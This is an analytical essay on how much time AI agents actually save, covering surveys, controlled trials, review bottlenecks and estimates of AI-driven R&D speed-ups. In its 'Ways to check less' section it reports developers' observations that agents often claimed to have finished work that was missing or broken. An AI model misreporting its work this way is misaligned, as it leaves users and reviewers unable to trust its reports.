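Before agents arrived, programmers spent 10% to 15% of their time reviewing colleagues' code, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), and a developer at Google spent about an hour getting each change from submission to final integration. Agents have increased the amount of code to read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, in which 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The respondents were volunteers and half of them used agents daily,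 so these shares may not hold for developers in general.

Instructing an agent also takes time, even after the first message. In the same survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. One wrote of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". Many avoid this work by not delegating. The survey found that 59% worked without an agent when that would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

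### Ways to check less

Automated tests are the quickest check, since a computer can run hundreds of them while a person reads one page. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of developers relied on them when reviewing agents' code. But a test checks only for problems its author thought of. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a note whose title says many changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, would not be merged into the project.

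Users can also read the agent's summary instead of the work itself, but the summary may be wrong. Of the surveyed developers, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A good description may also help a poor code change get accepted. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which agents' descriptions of their code changes were associated with whether projects accepted the changes, though better changes may also come with better descriptions.

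Sampling works well for finding common errors and badly for finding rare ones. Suppose an agent copies 100 prices into a spreadsheet and the user checks ten at random. If half the prices are wrong, the user will almost certainly notice. If two are wrong, the chance of missing both is

(90 ÷ 100) × (89 ÷ 99) ≈ 81%

That may be acceptable for a mailing list, where two wrong addresses mean two returned letters. It isn't acceptable for drug doses.

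A second model can read everything at prefill speed, but it may miss the same errors as the first, and someone still has to act on what it finds. Only 12% of the developers used another AI tool for review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that 85% to 87% of the reviews that AI agents started ended after the first comment. Conversations in which people reviewed other people's code were more often followed by code changes. People also exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, so agents may lengthen the reviews that people still do.

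Agents also ask for permission to act, for instance to run a command or open a file. Users can save time by approving these requests without reading them closely, and 64% of the developers often did so for at least one type of action. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% did. Their review may miss the damage, because deleting data or exposing a password can leave no trace in the code.

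### Professional writing with ChatGPT

An early experiment shows how much time people can save when they hardly check the model's output. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, two short writing tasks such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The experiment took place in early 2023, and MIT News reported its publication in *Science* that July.

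On the second task, people who weren't offered ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes. Those offered it took 11 minutes less, so they were about 1.7 times as fast. Professionals in the same occupations, who didn't know which texts had involved ChatGPT, also gave higher grades to the work of the group offered it. The speed ratio for people who actually used ChatGPT was probably higher, because a fifth of those offered it didn't use it and some of the comparison group did.

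The model's writing accounted for little of the remaining 16 minutes. At the rate McKinney measured for GPT-3.5-turbo in April 2023, generating a 500-word press release would take about 25 seconds.

Participants spent little time checking. A third said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. Those who edited it were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and their editing didn't raise their grades.

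This was reasonable because the tasks required clear and persuasive writing but not precise facts. Noy and Zhang point out that fact-checking would reduce the time savings in real work. The average saving was 11 minutes, so someone who had to confirm four figures at three minutes each would have finished sooner without ChatGPT.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

METR tested a much harder case, in which people had to meet a high standard on software they already knew well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours on average. The researchers then randomly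 assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

When developers could use AI tools, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own working time on each task, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. The trial therefore measured approximately how much time developers spent attending to each task until the result was accepted.

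The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked for forecasts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

METR's staff labelled screen recordings to see where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the model and review its output. Reviewing and cleaning up output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, this works out at roughly:

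- 119 minutes in total with AI
- 11 of them reviewing and cleaning up
- 5 of them waiting

If the model had answered instantly, the task would still have taken about 114 minutes. A more reliable model would have saved more time, since the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew better, and they said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. An expert who knows which line to change gains little from a model that can write 4,000 words a minute, and explaining the change may take longer than making it. The same developers might well have been faster with AI on a small new program.

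Whether AI saves time also depends on how people use it. In the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, Wang and colleagues found that AI made people 24.3% faster when it assisted with their usual way of working but 17.7% slower when it took over the work, largely because of the time spent checking and debugging.

The models in METR's trial are now many generations old, so the 19% slowdown it measured is weak evidence about current agents. Its finding that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed will stay useful for longer, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

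### Why the next trial couldn't measure the gain

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

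The returning developers took 18% less time, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks AI saved time, and that the true saving was probably larger than the table shows.

Some of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI stayed out of METR's trial. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made doing such tasks without AI less attractive.

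A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 110 minutes and the other five to 30 minutes. The total falls from 1,200 minutes to 700, a reduction of 42%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the measured reduction is 8%. The effect was probably smaller in METR's trial, where a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected.

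Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, leaving them out would make work without AI look faster than it was.

A reanalysis gives this explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mainly withheld tasks of this kind, the 6% average would understate the speedup. But 12% is still modest, and the submitted tasks can't show how much time AI would have saved on the tasks they withheld.

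METR's second problem was that time per task has no clear meaning when a developer does other work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, the agent runs for an hour, and the developer spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task takes 25 minutes of the developer's time but 85 minutes from start to finish, compared with 70 minutes by hand.

| What the developer records | With the agent | By hand | Speed ratio |
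|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish | 85 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.8 |
| Time spent on the task | 25 minutes | 70 minutes | 2.8 |

The agent makes the task slower by one measure and almost three times as fast by the other. If two such tasks overlap and the developer records 85 minutes for each, the log shows 170 minutes of work, though perhaps only 110 have passed. Developers in the trial told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

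METR concluded that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, speed developers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

### Estimates from transcripts and surveys

METR also tried a cheaper method, which needs nobody to work without AI. In a study published in February 2026, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, it calculated

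time-saving factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

METR estimated the time each person spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A period counted once even if the person was using several agents. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts.

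The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.5 or fewer for the others. Running more agents may save more time, but with seven people that effect is hard to separate from differences in skill or in the tasks.

METR regards the factors as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became, for several reasons:

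- People use agents for things they wouldn't otherwise do. In one sample of eight code changes, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.
- They use agents where they expect them to help. If someone is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, the factor for the whole day is 2.5.
- They specialise, so they would do their own tasks faster than the experienced engineer whom the language model had in mind.
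- The language model tended to overestimate. It usually gave longer times than staff did for the 34 cases that METR checked, and it often treated a task as successful if the user simply left without complaining.

The denominator may also be too small. A developer who reads a long change for half an hour without typing adds little or nothing to the count, even though this checking takes up their attention.

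METR's first reason matters because AI can greatly speed up a task that isn't worth much. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, includes 44 descriptions of work that people did only because they had an agent. Only one described the work as something that would have happened anyway, but more slowly.

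METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew how far developers had misjudged AI's effect in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic, or the trial may have made them too cautious.

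### From 269 minutes to 36

A much larger estimate comes from the company Perplexity. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks which take 269 minutes without an agent take 36 minutes with one, a ratio of about 7.5. The paper compares Perplexity's Search, which answers questions from web sources, with Computer, an agent that can also write files, run code and operate other services.

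The researchers drew 10,000 cases, from 8,357 users, in which the same user had sent almost exactly the same opening request to both products. This is a good way to ensure that the two products faced similar tasks, but the times are mostly assumptions.

Nobody observed a person taking 269 minutes. The researchers took the list of actions that Computer had performed and assigned each one the time a person might need:

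| Computer's action | Assumed human time |
|---|---|
| Run a terminal command | 5 minutes |
| Write a new file | 15 minutes |
| Edit a file | 10 minutes |
| Click or type in a web application | 30 seconds |
| Search the web or read a page | 0, because Search already does this |

If Computer ran 20 commands, wrote five files and edited five more, the task would count as 225 minutes of human work. The method assumes that a person would follow the same steps as the agent. If ten of the commands were failed attempts, they would still add 50 minutes to the estimate of human time, so an agent that made more failed attempts would appear to save more time.

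The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of measured running time and a fixed 10 minutes for the person to write the request and review the output. Users sent an average of 5.3 messages per Computer session, which leaves less than two minutes to write each message and check the reply. Computer also stopped to ask for approval, information or a file in 38% of sessions.

If checking took the same share of the human time as it did in GDPval, about 27%, it would add 73 minutes instead of 10:

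- 26 + 73 = 99 minutes
- 269 ÷ 99 ≈ 2.7

Yang and colleagues found that the agent would still save time if they had overestimated the human times by up to a factor of seven, or if oversight took up to four hours, 24 times as long as they assumed. They also asked a language model to estimate the human time from the request alone, and its estimates averaged 227 minutes. These tests make it likely that the agent saved time on tasks it did well, but they don't make 7.5 a reliable estimate of how much.

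The study also measures whether the work was right only indirectly, through signs of dissatisfaction in the user's next message, such as a correction or a repeated request. Clear signs followed 1.3% of Computer's replies and 2.9% of Search's. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, points out that a user who accepts a polished but flawed document counts as satisfied. Three of the four researchers work for Perplexity and the fourth is at Harvard Business School. Perplexity supplied all the data, and the study included no competitor's product.

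### When attention time and completion time diverge

An agent can save a person's time without finishing any sooner. In the hour-long run example, the task takes 85 minutes instead of 70, but the developer spends only 25 minutes on it. The run has to be long enough for the person to do something else. A user whose request takes 90 seconds will probably wait, and that counts as attention time. The agent also has to be able to work alone, because one that asks for approval every few minutes keeps the user at the screen.

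When an agent replaces someone else's work, the result can be ready sooner but take more of the supervisor's time. The bus report, for example, was ready much sooner but took twice as much of the officer's own time. A manager who replaces several assistants with agents could get every document sooner and have no time left to read them. This can't happen to someone who would otherwise do the whole job alone and is the only one supervising the agent. The time they spend can't exceed the time until the result is accepted, so if it is accepted sooner than they could have finished by hand, they have also spent less of their own time.

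Time spent supervising agents also varies in how tiring it is. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload but also found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Reading unfamiliar code and keeping track of changes across several files or agents were among the most demanding. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of technical users said agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said agents had raised it.

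Someone who keeps adding agents eventually runs out of time to instruct and check them. In the hour-long example, each task takes 25 minutes of the developer's time in every 85, so three agents keep her busy for 75 minutes and a fourth would have to wait for her. At full capacity she finishes a task every 25 minutes, compared with every 70 by hand. If the agents ran twice as fast, two would occupy her almost completely, and she would still finish at most one task every 25 minutes. To finish more, she would have to spend less time on each brief or check.

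## From finished tasks to finished projects

The developer with several agents finishes tasks almost three times as fast as by hand, but her projects may not reach users that much sooner, because someone else may have to review the code, test it or approve its release. Premise 5 therefore also has to hold for lead time, which runs until the result is in use.

### A project that is half coding

Suppose a project has ten features, and each needs five hours of coding and five hours of testing. One person doing everything needs 100 hours. If an agent makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes about 56 hours:

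- 50 ÷ 8 + 50 ≈ 56 hours
- 100 ÷ 56 ≈ 1.8

By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make the project only twice as fast.

The gain is smaller if one person only programs and another only tests. Without the agent, the programmer hands over a feature every five hours, and the tester finishes the last one after 55 hours. With the agent, the programmer finishes all ten features in just over six hours, but the tester still needs five hours for each. The last feature waits almost 40 hours to be tested, and the project takes 51 hours, so it is only 1.1 times as fast.

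The programmer now has nothing to do for most of the week. If she can also test, and the two of them split the testing evenly, they finish in about 28 hours, nearly twice as fast as before.

Cheap coding can also replace some of the other work. Suppose a program that imitates customers' behaviour would save 20 hours of testing but take 40 hours to write by hand. Nobody would write it. With the agent it takes five hours, and one person can now do the whole project in about 41 hours:

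- 6 hours of coding the features
- 5 hours of coding the imitation customers
- 30 hours of testing

That is 2.4 times as fast, which is above the limit set by Amdahl's law because that limit assumes testing still takes 50 hours. How much a project gains from faster coding therefore depends on whether people can move to the slow part and whether some of it can be automated.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

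Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR has estimated how eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the new code is as useful as the old, and that AI speeds up nothing except coding. In his simplest model, output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

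A more general model uses the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If coding becomes s times faster per hour, and researchers divide their time in the best way, output rises by a factor of

(½ × s^(σ − 1) + ½)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

At σ = 0 the two kinds of work can't replace each other, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √s, the simplest model. The table gives the conditions under which researchers would produce eight times as much code.

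| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes. The harder other work is to replace, the less of their time researchers spend coding, and the more AI must have sped up coding for them to produce eight times as much.

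If σ were 0, each piece of code would need as much other work as before, so researchers could at most double their code, even if writing it took no time. The eightfold rise therefore means that researchers have found ways to use more code per hour of other work, or that much of the extra code is worth little.

The main objections to Kwa's estimate concern the value of the code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as it used to be, the real increase in code per person is 4.4-fold rather than eightfold, and total output rises by a factor of about 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It then rose to 5.8 times that level in early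 2026 and later to eight times.

Engineers also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the report on METR's trial, suggested that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Total output would then rise only 1.6-fold. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

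But AI probably speeds up some work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. Kwa thinks coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, probably to about 2.5 times the old level. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Research also needs computers to run experiments, and speeding up the researchers doesn't speed up the computers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a rough formula in which the pace of AI progress rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, if researchers worked 2.8 times as fast, AI would progress 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would require them to work 3.5 times as fast.

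Anthropic has already found some of the new bottlenecks. Code review by people became one as engineers merged more code, and the company reports that its employees now have far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue.

### What doubling the code did to review

A queue can become slow well before the reviewer runs out of time. In the simplest textbook model, where work arrives at random and jobs vary in length, the average time from submitting a change to getting it back is

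review time ÷ (1 − share of the reviewer's time that is busy)

Suppose a review takes an hour and reviews fill 45% of the reviewer's time. A change then comes back after 1.8 hours on average. If developers submit twice as many changes, reviews fill 90% of the reviewer's time and the average rises to 10 hours, more than five times as long.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that went through such a doubling. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told each engineer to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The company set no limit on their use of AI tools. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

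Pull requests per active developer rose 2.1-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attributed a 1.5-fold rise to AI.

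The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes:

| | Change from early 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | from 89% to 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | from about 19% to about 84% |
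| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | from about 39% to about 21% |

The company avoided a much longer queue by letting more changes skip human review. People still approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, so each reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and AI-written features didn't need an unusual number of quick fixes. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear, or about code that works but is hard for the next developer to understand.

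Individual code changes that the company labelled as AI-written took 22% longer, from the first saved code until someone merged or closed them, than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The labelled changes may have been harder, which would explain some of the delay, but the average time across the whole company also rose.

In other projects, by contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes written by each agent it examined were merged faster, on average, than changes written by people. This may be partly because developers give agents simpler tasks. Many agent-written changes also get no human review, according to studies cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

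A customer may get a requested feature sooner even if each change takes longer to merge, because these studies start timing only when a developer begins to write code and leave out the wait before that. For example, a new request waits two months if a team completes 212 changes a month and already has 424 requests waiting. If the team doubles its output and the list doesn't grow, the wait falls to one month, which saves more time than a few extra days in review add. But if customers respond by asking for more, the wait may not fall at all.

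### Releases and untested ideas

Merged code still has to become a product. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, developers were doing about 2.2 times as much coding for each release:

- 2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2

Some releases may have contained more features, and some of the code may have gone into projects that nobody released. In either case, a forecast of how much sooner software would come out would have been far too optimistic if it was based on coding activity. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) adds that the same research found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. One possible reason is that most people need only one app for a given task, such as keeping a to-do list.

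A gap between individual and company output had already appeared by 2024. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that by the time of that year's DORA survey of tens of thousands of developers, most people expected AI to make individuals more productive. But organisations were already delivering software more slowly and with less stability.

Science has a similar problem, but the bottleneck is experiments rather than code review. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

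Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week lets a scientist do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. Scientists estimated this saving themselves, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was saving them time. If a scientist spends the seven hours thinking of new hypotheses, but her laboratory can test only one a month, results arrive no sooner, although a longer list can still help her choose the most promising one to test first. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

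### A proof in 88 hours

Some projects have taken much less calendar time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems since 2000. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

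That adds up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years for one agent running without a break. A single agent might have needed less time, because the 10,000 agents probably repeated some of each other's attempts, or it might never have found the proof. Most of the saving in calendar time came from running so many agents at once. A model ten times faster, working alone, would still have taken far longer. A computer checked the proof, so mathematicians didn't have to wait for referees to check it.

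The 88 hours may leave out an important part of the work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the lead time should include the time he and Alpöge spent on the method, and the agents' run was only the last stage.

### A year of progress in six months

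METR has studied a much broader project, the improvement of Anthropic's models. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. An improvement that used to take a year would take six months at 2 times the earlier speed, about nine months at 1.3 times and four months at 3 times.

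The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index scores of Anthropic's models, including some that it hasn't released, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in METR's analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look bigger than it was.

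Spending is the main rival explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd puts the growth in Anthropic's revenue at about tenfold a year, and revenue pays for chips and staff. But spending that grows at a constant rate can't easily explain why progress sped up, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. More staff, better data or more experiments could still have contributed. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. Its guess is that AI's share is about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At that share, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

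Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

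Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains for themselves. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold gain for every researcher would make progress 3.9 times as fast, above METR's range. Making progress 1.8 times as fast would require only a 2.9-fold gain, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.8. The match is encouraging, but it depends on three rough estimates, and Kwa's uses data from several months earlier.

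### What the fast projects have in common

OpenAI and Anthropic could both check results quickly, because a computer can verify a proof and benchmarks can score a new model. The software company in He and colleagues' study had no equally good test of whether a change was sound, so it had to choose between waiting for reviewers and doing without them. METR's estimate is also harder to apply to work like this, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and progress on other tasks may have been slower.

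Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, though nobody would have done it without Claude. Many agents could work on such fixes at once because one fix seldom has to wait for another. In another project, Anthropic's agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents had a numerical score to improve, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

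Finally, few people outside the two companies could delay the work. OpenAI's agents needed nobody's permission to try another approach to the proof, and Anthropic can start a new experiment as soon as it has the chips. By contrast, a drug company has to wait 20 years to learn the effects of taking a medicine for 20 years, however quickly it designs the medicine.

The bus report could meet the first two conditions. The officer can check its prices, and several agents could research batteries, routes and charging at the same time. Since the committee doesn't meet for ten days, though, the council gains nothing from having the report in two hours instead of nine. The council could call a special meeting, much as the software company let changes skip human review. But if councillors would have used the ten days to talk to bus drivers, an earlier vote would mean deciding without hearing from them.
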